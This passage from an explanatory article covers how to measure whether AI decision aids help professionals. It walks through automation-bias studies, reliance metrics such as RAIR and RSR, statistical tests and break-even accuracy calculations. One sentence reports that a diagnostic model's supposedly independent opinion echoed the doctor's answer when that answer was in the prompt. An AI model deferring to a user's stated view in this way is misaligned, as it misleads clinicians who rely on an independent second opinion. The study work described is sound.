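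The chatbots in these two trials are now several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher alone. Whether users would also do better depends partly on how they work with the aid. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of written cases and scoring as the GPT-4 trial, but had doctors paste the whole case into a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. Doctors averaged 82% or 85%, depending on whether they answered before or after seeing its opinion, compared with 75% using conventional resources. This suggests the earlier trial's poor result was not inevitable, even with a model of the same family.

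### What an average over hundreds of experiments can say

Single trials have had conflicting results, so a reader may want an average. The largest meta-analysis is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which AI agents update as new studies appear. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two conditions) from 420 papers on people working with generative AI.

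To combine results on different scales, the researchers converted each one to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between individual scores:

g = (average with the aid − average of the comparator) ÷ standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples

If unaided people average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that aided people average about 75.

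Aided people did better than unaided people, by an average g of 0.53, but worse than the better of person or AI alone, with an average g of −0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself, and those that did may differ from the rest. This comparison is also slightly harsh on aided people, because whichever of person and AI scored higher in an experiment will sometimes have scored higher by chance.

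The same team's 2024 analysis found a similar pattern in a set of studies that barely overlaps with the newer one. It used 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and the average effect was 0.64 compared with people alone and −0.23 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. This explanation fits the bird and hotel examples, but the team did not test it directly.

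For someone judging a particular aid, the variation matters more than the average. I² estimates the share of variation among results that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Here it was 92.9% for the comparison with unaided people and 93.8% for the comparison with the better of the two. The confidence interval around 0.53, which runs from 0.45 to 0.61, shows how precisely the researchers know the average, not the range where most aids fall. If three quarters of aids had a g of 0.8 and the other quarter had a g of −0.3, the average would still be about 0.53, even though one aid in four made its users perform worse.

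The average also mixes outcomes that a buyer would want to see separately. A positive g can mean fewer errors, faster work or more creative writing. The average doesn't show what happens in cases where the aid fails. The analysis excludes rule-based decision aids, such as Skitka's message panel and ordinary prescribing alerts.

The 0.53 figure may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which often happens when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Removing outlying experiments lowered the figure to 0.45 and moved the −0.35 to −0.20, though neither changed sign. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The general finding that aids usually help people but rarely beat the best single performer is probably sound. It's a reasonable starting expectation for a new aid, but it doesn't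 replace testing that aid.

### Separate groups, a break between readings, or answering first

An assessor who runs a test has to decide who will provide the unaided baseline. Skitka used separate groups, which kept people from carrying memories or habits from one condition into the other. But people differ a great deal in skill, so a test with separate groups needs many participants to detect a modest effect. Goh and colleagues planned their 50-physician trial to detect a difference of 8 points, and Agarwal and colleagues judged separate groups of radiologists too expensive for detecting anything but very large effects.

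Separate groups are easier to use when people are doing their normal work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2025 trial, assigned 103 clusters of clinical officers to work with or without a language-model aid and analysed 9,347 patient visits. Because the trial assigned clinicians instead of individual patients, no clinician was meant to switch between aided and unaided work. A clinician who switched might have applied lessons from the aid to later "unaided" patients.

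In the second design, the same people judge the same cases twice, once with the aid and once without, with a break in between so that they forget the details. Each person then serves as their own comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 both times. Because both groups chose it equally often without the AI, it's reasonable to conclude that experience protected people from the bad advice, which the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues couldn't show.

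The main weakness of this design is that Taib's readers always worked alone first and with the AI second. They detected fewer cancers in the second round and also cleared more cancer-free women, and both changes would appear if the readers had simply become less inclined to mark anything. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports some evidence against this explanation, which is that readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. Randomising the order would have given a firmer answer. Agarwal and colleagues randomised it, left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and found that order affected the radiologists' speed but not their accuracy.

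A break between the unaided and aided readings also can't keep them separate if users are then shown their first answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents waited four weeks before reading the same mammograms with AI, but then saw their own first ratings. As the paper acknowledges, this measured how residents revise an earlier answer rather than how they read with AI from the start.

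In the third design, people answer a case alone, see the aid's advice immediately, and answer again. The physicians using CORA and the pathologists estimating tumour cells worked this way. This design needs few people and no waiting between answers, and it shows exactly which answers changed. But the second answer also benefits from a second look, so some of the improvement might have occurred without the advice. A control group that reconsiders its answers unaided would show how much.

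A more serious limitation is that answering first cannot reveal omission errors caused by not looking. Suppose an AI fails to mark a small cancer at the edge of a mammogram. A radiologist who sees the AI's output from the start may concentrate on the marked areas and never search the edge. A radiologist who must answer first has to search the whole image before seeing the output, so the missing mark cannot affect that search. The test can still detect cases where a radiologist finds the cancer and then dismisses it because the AI did not mark it, but that mistake is probably less common.

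Eye-tracking suggests that it matters whether people see the AI's output before they search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading mammograms with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. The same habit makes them more likely to miss something when the AI misses it too. A test that makes people search first would remove both the benefit and the risk.

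Having users answer first can also understate commission errors, because people tend to stand by what they have already written. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings along with the image, and the others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when it disagreed. The tumour-cell experiment may therefore understate how often wrong advice misleads pathologists who see the AI's estimate from the start.

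The evidence is mixed. Fogliato found no such effect in an earlier experiment with lay participants, and Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in total scores between doctors who consulted the AI before answering and those who consulted it afterwards. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Having users answer first may therefore hide some of an aid's benefit as well as some of its harm. It can also affect the AI's advice, since Everett's team noticed that the AI's supposedly independent opinion seemed to echo the doctor's answer when that answer was already in the prompt.

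None of these objections applies when users will have to answer before seeing the aid's answer in their actual work. Some organisations require this as a safeguard against automation bias, and for them a test in which users answer first is realistic. But if prescribing software shows its alerts while the doctor is still writing the order, the test needs to show them then too.

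## Counting the errors an aid removes and the errors it adds

When people answer a case alone and then again with an aid's advice, their answer can stay right, stay wrong, change from wrong to right, or change from right to wrong. In the CORA study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions this way, for a total of 736 decisions.

| | Right with CORA | Wrong with CORA | Total |
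|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Only changed answers affect the number of errors. After seeing CORA's advice, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers. Their accuracy rose from 521 of 736 (70.8%) to 608 of 736 (82.6%).

The 110 corrections are an estimate of removed errors, which people make without the aid and avoid with it. The 23 reversals are an estimate of added errors, which people make with the aid and would have avoided without it. The net change is added errors minus removed errors, here 23 − 110 = −87. A negative number means fewer errors in total. These figures are estimates because no group in this study took a second look without CORA.

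Someone who knows only the two accuracy figures can't work out how many errors CORA added. Accuracy would have risen by the same amount if the physicians had corrected 87 wrong answers and introduced no errors, or if they had corrected all 215 of their wrong answers and changed 128 right answers to wrong ones. Few evaluations report more than accuracy. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

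Counting how often people follow an aid isn't enough to tell how many errors it removes or adds. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of ten yes-or-no decisions on which an AI is right seven times. Suppose a user follows seven of the ten recommendations. If she follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, she gets all ten decisions right. If she follows the three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, she gets four right.

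When separate groups work with and without the aid, nobody can fill in the table, because no participant has answered both with and without it. The 11 errors prevented and 6 added per 100 events in Skitka's simulator are differences between groups, so they may hide some errors that the aid added on events where it worked.

### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

The table doesn't show which of CORA's answers were right. To account for this, Chanda and colleagues used two measures from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which users switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which users kept the right answer when they were initially right and the aid was wrong.

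RAIR = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

A user with perfect judgement would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always followed the aid would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse.

Comparing RAIR with 1 − RSR, the share of right answers that users gave up when the aid was wrong, shows whether users can tell good advice from bad. If the two are equal, users switch to bad advice as readily as to good. CORA's physicians switched in 64% of the cases where they should have and gave up 35% of their right answers when the aid was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference.

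Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the user's initial answer matched the aid's. If a physician first picks B, the aid also picks B, and her final answer is B, nobody can tell whether she relied on the aid or on herself. Counting these cases as successful reliance would make any aid look better than it is if its users already knew most of the answers.

The two rates are connected to the overall gain in accuracy by a simple formula:

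Net gain = P(user wrong, aid right) × RAIR − P(user right, aid wrong) × (1 − RSR)

Here P(user wrong, aid right) is the share of all cases in which the user was wrong at first and the aid was right, and P(user right, aid wrong) is the share in which it was the other way round. For CORA:

(171 ÷ 736) × 0.643 − (48 ÷ 736) × 0.354 = 14.9% − 2.3% = 12.6 percentage points

The actual gain was 11.8 points. The formula is exact only if no user switches between a right and a wrong answer when the user and the aid start out both right or both wrong. Six decisions by physicians using CORA broke this condition. The RSR cases account for 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned. In the other six, the physician chose the right answer, saw CORA choose it too, and switched to a wrong one.

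Chanda and colleagues don't explain these six reversals. Some may be misclicks, and in others the physician may have read a cited source as contradicting the answer. The reversals would count as added errors if something on CORA's screen caused them, though not as commission errors, because the advice was right. A report that gave only RAIR and RSR would omit about a quarter of the cases in which physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one.

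The six reversals also show roughly how often physicians changed a right answer for no good reason. They changed a right answer in 6 of 473 decisions (1.3%) when CORA agreed with them, and in 17 of 48 (35%) when CORA gave a wrong answer. Agreement probably made them less likely to reconsider, so 1.3% may be too low, but random changes of mind are unlikely to explain much of the 35%.

The formula also shows why we can't tell from RAIR and RSR alone whether an aid helps. CORA's advice could have corrected a physician in 171 cases and misled one in only 48. If those two numbers were swapped and the rates stayed the same, the physicians would have corrected about 31 wrong answers and abandoned about 61 right ones.

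CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), 36 more than the physicians got right with its help. The physicians lost 17 right answers by following bad advice and missed 61 corrections by rejecting good advice. By count, under-reliance was the larger problem, although the count doesn't measure how much harm each error would do. Schemmer and colleagues point out that users who cannot detect an aid's errors get the most answers right by always following either the aid or their own judgment, whichever is better on average.

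### When a source seemed to support the wrong answer

CORA displayed passages from clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook alongside its answer. Physicians judged whether each passage supported that answer before giving their own final answer. Their reliance on CORA differed sharply depending on that judgement.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
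|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who had the right answer gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported a wrong answer from CORA. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without containing the evidence that would settle the question, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians did not reliably tell such passages from real support.

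Physicians had good reason to give weight to apparent support from a source, because CORA was more likely to be right when it was present. Among disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when a source seemed to support its answer and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. Physicians gained far more from trusting apparent support (93 corrections) than they lost (15 reversals), but those 15 reversals were nearly all of the cases in which they gave up a right answer for wrong advice.

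The result is also uncertain. With only 23 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers didn't assign source quality at random, and physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

Explanations can have a similar double effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the AI's answer. Explanations with examples also lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, and their confidence intervals range from almost no difference to a large one. Still, anything that makes advice more convincing may raise RAIR and lower RSR, so total accuracy can rise even as the aid's errors become harder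 to catch.

### One behaviour, four different rates

Researchers often report how frequently wrong advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, but they use different denominators. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) describes an experiment that shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Twenty-six British family doctors (GPs) each wrote prescriptions for 20 written scenarios, saw a simulated system's advice on each, and could then change their prescriptions. The advice was right in 364 of the 520 cases and wrong in 156.

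The GPs got 262 prescriptions right before the advice (50.4%) and 303 after it (58.3%). They corrected 68 wrong prescriptions and changed 27 right ones to wrong ones. The table compares those 27 with the 17 right answers that the physicians using CORA abandoned when CORA was wrong.

| Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of | Goddard's GPs | CORA's physicians |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 27 of 520 (5.2%) | 17 of 736 (2.3%) |
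| Cases the user got right alone | 27 of 262 (10.3%) | 17 of 521 (3.3%) |
| Cases with wrong advice | 27 of 156 (17.3%) | 17 of 92 (18.5%) |
| Cases with wrong advice that the user got right alone | about 27 of 79 (34%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Goddard doesn't report the figure of 79. It depends on the assumption that the GPs were right on their own equally often whether or not the advice was wrong, which is reasonable because she randomised which scenarios came with wrong advice.

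When their own judgment was right and the advice was wrong, the GPs and CORA's physicians followed the advice about equally often. The GPs were misled in more than twice as large a share of all cases because their advice was wrong more often, 30% of the time compared with 12.5% for CORA's.

A real difference appears in how the GPs used good advice. By the same kind of estimate, they were wrong while the advice was right in about 181 cases and corrected 68 of them, for a RAIR of about 38%. They were barely more likely to switch to right advice than to give up a right answer for wrong advice. Goddard's own test is consistent with this. Of the 95 changes between right and wrong prescriptions, 28% went the wrong way, about what one would expect from people who couldn't tell good advice from bad when 30% of it was bad. The GPs did better with the system mainly because most of its advice was right.

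CORA's sources may have helped its physicians tell good advice from bad, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. When Goddard asked her GPs what mattered in such a system, they most often mentioned a rationale for the advice. General distrust was not enough to protect them from bad advice. Four GPs called the simulator unreliable, but all four still changed prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two changed correct prescriptions to wrong ones.

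Goddard's thesis also includes a systematic review of 74 earlier studies. Four of them measured how often right answers became wrong after people consulted a computer system, and the rates ranged from 6% to 11% of all cases. In one of the four, which tested two diagnostic programs in 1999, doctors added the right diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and dropped it in 6%. In another, from 2005, clinicians' accuracy rose from 29% to 50%, while 7% of all answers went from right to wrong. Since only 29% of the answers were right to begin with, the clinicians lost about a quarter of their right answers.

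The best-known figure from the review is that wrong advice raises the risk of error by 26%. Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments that compared people given erroneous computer output with people working without it. Those given the output made errors in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it. After weighting the experiments, the increase in risk was 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%.

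The 26% increase covers only cases in which the computer was wrong, so it does not mean that decision aids raise the total number of errors by 26%. It is also relative to the 42 errors per 100 cases that people made without advice, to which wrong advice added about 12. Three of the four experiments involved heart traces. The fourth compared how well nurses caught medication errors using computer-generated and handwritten drug orders, which is quite different from deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

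Studies are difficult to compare because they report results differently. Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) found large discrepancies in how researchers reported automation bias, and few studies that tested it statistically against a control condition. Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found that the measures were still fragmented. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so we would learn little about professionals from them even if they had used a common measure. An assessor who reads that an aid "misled users in 7% of cases" should find out which cases the percentage is based on before comparing it with other results.

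### Answers that are not simply right or wrong

The 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* needs the same care because it is the 38 right answers lost to wrong advice as a share of all 560 aided estimates. The paper doesn't report how many initially right estimates received wrong advice, so readers can't calculate RSR from it.

The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in the same 20 images twice, two weeks apart. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it and the true value fell on the same side of 25%, the tumour content that direct DNA sequencing requires.

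On average, the AI made the estimates more accurate. Without a time limit, the average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. With a ten-second limit, which applied to half the images, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But in the 67 cases where participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, they moved to the correct side 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times.

Both results can be true because an estimate can move closer to the true value but end up on the wrong side of the cutoff for sequencing. Suppose that 27% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 36%, the AI estimates 12%, and the pathologist settles on 24%. Her error shrinks from 9 points to 3, but her judgement of whether the sample is suitable for sequencing changes from right to wrong. The pathologists in the study compromised in roughly this way. In the study's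 statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55.

The 38 and the 29 are not enough to conclude that the AI made classification worse. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the paper doesn't count the estimates that crossed the line against the AI's advice. People's estimates also vary between sessions, so some of these crossings would probably have happened without the AI.

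The pathologists changed 19 right estimates to wrong ones both with and without the time limit, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Where answers are numbers, an assessor should therefore report the size of the errors as well as their number. The pathologists also relied on the AI more under the time limit, averaging 0.54 with it and 0.48 without it on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

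Conversations with chatbots are harder to fit into a before-and-after table. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a chatbot's advice is spread over a conversation, and its early replies can shape the user's later questions. A reply may also be partly right. If a user accepts a chatbot's argument but rejects its recommendation, it's unclear whether she relied on the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text appears in the user's own writing, tracking the chatbot's influence from turn to turn, and checking whether users achieved what they wanted.

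Text overlap measures reliance, not how many errors the chatbot added. When the work ends in a definite decision, such as a diagnosis or a dose, users can record their decision before they open the chatbot and again when they finish. The table then covers the whole conversation but can't show which reply changed the user's mind.

### Testing whether the difference is real

The usual test for a before-and-after table is McNemar's test. It ignores the unchanged answers and asks whether the changed ones could plausibly have split evenly between improvements and reversals:

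χ² = (removed errors − added errors)² ÷ (removed errors + added errors)

If the aid made no difference overall, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is (110 − 23)² ÷ 133, or about 57, for CORA and (68 − 27)² ÷ 95, or about 18, for Goddard's GPs. The pathologists' 29 and 38 give 1.2, which chance could easily produce.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs of answers are independent, but in these studies they aren't. Each of CORA's physicians made 16 decisions, and a physician who tends to defer to computers may make several changes of the same kind. Treating those changes as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

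One solution is to calculate a single figure for each person. Chanda and colleagues used a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare each physician's accuracy with and without CORA. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse, so the overall gain is not in doubt. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for RAIR and RSR with a bootstrap clustered by physician. They drew 46 physicians at random from the original 46, allowing repeats, recalculated the rates from all of their answers, and did this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the rates depend on which physicians took part.

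Three physicians answered many of the same questions, so a single wrong answer from CORA could mislead all three. Resampling only the physicians doesn't account for this, so the published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. A statistical model that includes both the physician and the question would account for repeated answers by the same physician and to the same question.

A convincing result for the net change can coexist with a very poor estimate of the added errors. CORA's 736 decisions included only 48 in which the physician was right and CORA wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for RSR runs from 51% to 78%. On these figures, physicians may give up as few as a fifth or as many as half of their right answers when CORA contradicts them. The number of added errors to expect from wrong advice is:

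Number of cases × P(user right, aid wrong) × (1 − RSR)

To estimate an RSR of about 65% to within 5 percentage points, an assessor would need about 350 cases in which the user's first answer was right and the aid was wrong. At CORA's rate of 48 such cases in 736 decisions, that would take about 5,400 decisions, or about 335 physicians answering 16 questions each, and more if their answers are not independent. If the aid were wrong half as often, the number of decisions needed would roughly double. Even if CORA's physicians had kept all 48 of their right answers, the true rate of giving in to wrong advice could still have been as high as 6%, because the sample is so small.

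Professionals are hard to recruit in such numbers. Goddard calculated that she needed 72 GPs. She sent invitations to about 3,000 email addresses in her main mailing and ended up with 26 GPs who finished. She had to drop a planned comparison of GPs with and without time pressure. Less experienced GPs changed their prescriptions significantly more often. They also seemed to lose more right answers, but with only 27 lost answers in total, she couldn't rule out chance (p = 0.07).

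An assessor can get enough cases without recruiting more participants by planting errors in the advice, as Goddard did by making 30% of it wrong. This improves the estimate of RSR but makes the aid's overall effect look worse than it would be in use. The assessor can correct for this by putting the aid's real error rate into the net gain formula. The correction works only if people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, which is doubtful because of learned carelessness.

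## Finding how accurate an aid must be before it helps

If an experiment measures how users perform when an aid is right and when it is wrong, an assessor can work out how often the aid must be right for users to do better with it than without it.

Let g be the accuracy, in percentage points, that users gain over unaided people on cases where the aid is right. Let l be the accuracy they lose on cases where it is wrong. If p is the aid accuracy, the share of cases on which the aid is right, then:

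Change in users' accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × l

The aid helps if p × g is larger than (1 − p) × l. Rearranging this gives the break-even accuracy, at which removed and added errors balance:

Break-even accuracy = l ÷ (g + l)

Suppose users gain 10 points when the aid is right and lose 30 when it is wrong. One failure then cancels three successes, so the aid has to be right more than 75% of the time to help. This break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss, so it is the same for users who gain 20 points and lose 60, although the aid affects them twice as much.

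### Applying the rule to the flight simulator

On the 88 events that Skitka's aid handled correctly, people with the aid got 94.35% right and people without it got 81.65%, so g is 12.7 percentage points. On the 12 events where the aid failed, the aided group got 47.0% right and the unaided group 98.6%, so l is 51.6 points.

Break-even accuracy = 51.6 ÷ (12.7 + 51.6) = 80%

The aid's users got more events right than people without it because the aid was right on 88% of events. If it had been right on 75%, and g and l had stayed the same, its users would have got about three fewer events right per 100 than people without it.

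How accurate an aid must be before it helps depends on how it fails. When the aid stayed silent, its users scored 37.7 points lower than the unaided group, and when it gave a wrong directive, they scored 65.5 points lower. An aid that failed only by staying silent would therefore break even at about 75% accuracy, and one that failed only by giving wrong directives would break even at about 84%.

The break-even accuracy also depends on which events the aid fails on. If the 12 failure events had been as hard for unaided people as the ordinary ones, the unaided group would have got 81.65% of them right. The loss would then be 34.6 points and the break-even accuracy 73%. The 73% is probably a little low, because it assumes that the aided group would still have got 47% right on harder events. A reasonable guess for the break-even accuracy is between 73% and 80% if the aid's failures are unrelated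 to how hard a case is for people.

These figures look more precise than they are. The confidence interval for the aided group's overall lead runs from 0.5 to 9.5 events. If we hold l at 51.6 and adjust g to match each end of that interval, the break-even accuracy ranges from 74% to 87%.

### What the rule assumes

The rule's main assumption, that g and l stay the same as the aid's accuracy changes, is probably false. People who see an aid fail often will follow less of its advice, good and bad, so both g and l should shrink. When failures are rare, learned carelessness should make l grow. Skitka's g and l come from an aid that was right 88% of the time, so using them to predict results at 80% or 99% is extrapolation.

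For highly accurate aids, we can bound the extrapolation's error. If the simulator's aid had been right 99% of the time, and its users had become so careless that they got every failure event wrong, they would have lost at most 98.6 points on 1% of events, an overall loss of about one event per 100. They would have gained more than 12 points on the other 99%. As long as g held up, carelessness about failures could not have left users worse off overall than with no aid, though it would have made each failure much more dangerous.

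The rule also assumes that the aid's accuracy was measured on the same mix of cases as g and l. This is easy to get wrong when problems are rare. If one drug order in 100 is dangerous, software that never gives an alert is right on 99% of orders but useless. An assessor who puts that 99% into the formula, along with a g measured only on cases where the software gave correct alerts, will badly overestimate the benefit.

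### Experiments with no advice, right advice and wrong advice

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues has all three conditions the rule requires. When the software was wrong, it both missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alarm about a safe one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
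| Errors of both kinds per 100 scenarios | 56.5 | 13.6 | 142.1 |

Correct alerts removed 42.9 errors per 100 scenarios and wrong alerts added 85.6, so the break-even accuracy is 67%. For the dangerous drugs alone, correct alerts removed 40.8 errors per 100 scenarios and wrong alerts added 28.7, so the break-even accuracy is 41%.

The software was wrong in about half of the scenarios where students had it. At that rate, they would make about 78 errors per 100 scenarios, well above the 56.5 they made with no alerts. The higher figure reflects the large number of planted errors, which would make the software look harmful in a simple comparison of aided and unaided scenarios. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a similar warning about the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If the prescribing software had been right in 90% of scenarios, and students had responded to it in the same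 way, they would have made about 26 errors per 100, or about 20 if it had been right in 95%.

Even this reweighting overstates the software's benefit, because every scenario contained a dangerous drug, and most real orders don't. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 orders, 20 are dangerous. The software flags 18 of them and gives false alarms on 98 of the 980 safe orders, so it is right on 900 orders, or 90%. At the students' error rates, the number of dangerous drugs that get through falls from about 10 to about 3. But each false alarm raises the chance of leaving out a safe drug from 7.4% to 64.3%, which adds about 56 errors, so the software causes about 49 more errors than it prevents.

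The real result would probably be less lopsided. A doctor who gets five false alarms for every true one will not keep following 64% of them, though she may start to override the true ones too. Leaving out a safe drug is also often less serious than prescribing a dangerous one, and a simple count of errors doesn't reflect that. Still, the example shows why an assessor needs separate figures for missed problems and false alarms, since the 90% figure alone would not have revealed the trouble.

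Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs of chronic wounds whether the skin showed maceration (softening and swelling from long contact with fluid). Participants worked first without AI and then with its recommendations, some of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a correct recommendation, and accuracy fell when the recommendation was wrong. The overall effect compared with the unaided phase was "equivocal".

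Two related papers from the same research group can be used to estimate the percentages behind an odds ratio of 10, which does not mean that people were right ten times as often. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues gave 210 clinicians the same task, with half of the recommendations wrong. Participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, counting each "not sure" as half an agreement, so they were right about 61% of the time in those cases. Multiplying the odds by ten raises 61% to about 94%. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) found that 481 healthcare professionals without AI were right 79.3% of the time.

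On these figures, g is about 15 points, l is about 18, and the break-even accuracy is about 55%. If half of the recommendations were wrong, average accuracy would be between 77% and 78%, slightly below the unaided 79.3%, which fits the "equivocal" result. The research group's own image classifier was right 77% of the time in its original testing and 90% of the time on a set of 30 especially clear images. Reweighting the results to those rates gives an aided accuracy of about 86% or 91%, which is 7 to 11 points above that of unaided clinicians.

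This estimate combines different participants and different photographs, so it suggests that the real classifier would help but is not reliable enough to show by how much. The 90% figure has a confidence interval from 73% to 98%. The researchers told the 210 clinicians to expect recommendations but did not warn them that some could be wrong. Clinicians who had been warned might have followed fewer of the wrong ones.

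In radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* gives g and l almost directly. Participants interpreted images, saw the AI's decision and a heatmap, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. The students gained 4.4 points overall, which implies that the AI was right on only about 62% of their cases, still above their break-even accuracy of about 42%. But they became 3.4 points less accurate on images that did show disease or injury, so an aid can be above break-even over a whole set of cases and still be below it on the ones that matter most.

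The table adds Goddard's family doctors and the physicians who used CORA. The previous section broke down their results by whether the advice was right. The figures for prescribing alerts are errors per 100 scenarios, and the others are percentage points.

| Experiment | g | l | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 12.7 | 51.6 | 80% |
| Prescribing alerts, both kinds of error | 42.9 | 85.6 | 67% |
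| Wound photographs (estimated) | 15 | 18 | 55% |
| Dermatology questions with CORA | 16.1 | 18.5 | 53% |
| Family doctors' prescriptions | 18.7 | 17.3 | 48% |
| Radiography, students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% |
| Radiography, all participants | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% |

In the experiments with the four lowest figures, people answered alone before they saw the advice, which can hide some of an aid's harm. The break-even accuracies would probably be higher if people saw the aid's output from the start. The 26% figure is also an extreme extrapolation, because people wouldn't go on using an aid in the same way if it was wrong three times out of four.

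### Why people who can't spot errors need a better aid

Part of the variation in the table comes from how well people do alone. Suppose that unaided people are right on a share u of cases, whether or not the aid is right. When they disagree with the aid and one of the two is right, they adopt the aid's answer a fixed share f of the time, regardless of which it is. They gain f × (1 − u) when the aid is right and lose f × u when it is wrong. Putting these into the rule gives:

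Break-even accuracy = (f × u) ÷ (f × (1 − u) + f × u) = u

The rate at which people follow the aid, f, cancels out. People who can't tell good advice from bad will make as many errors with the aid as without it if it is exactly as accurate as they are, however often they follow it. If the aid is more or less accurate than they are, following it more often makes the gain or loss larger.

Goddard's family doctors, who could barely tell good advice from bad, come close to this case. They got 50.4% of prescriptions right alone, and their break-even accuracy was 48%. CORA's physicians, who could partly tell the difference, were right 70.8% of the time alone, and their break-even accuracy was 53%. They could therefore have benefited from an aid less accurate than themselves.

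As a rough starting point before running any trial, an assessor can require the aid to be more accurate than its users on the cases where they'll use it, unless there is reason to think they can recognise its mistakes.

### The 70% rule of thumb

Human-factors researchers have often used a single threshold instead. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon collected 35 data points from 20 studies and plotted people's performance, relative to having no aid, against the aid's accuracy. The fitted line crossed zero at an accuracy of about 0.70, below which people did worse on average with the aid than without it.

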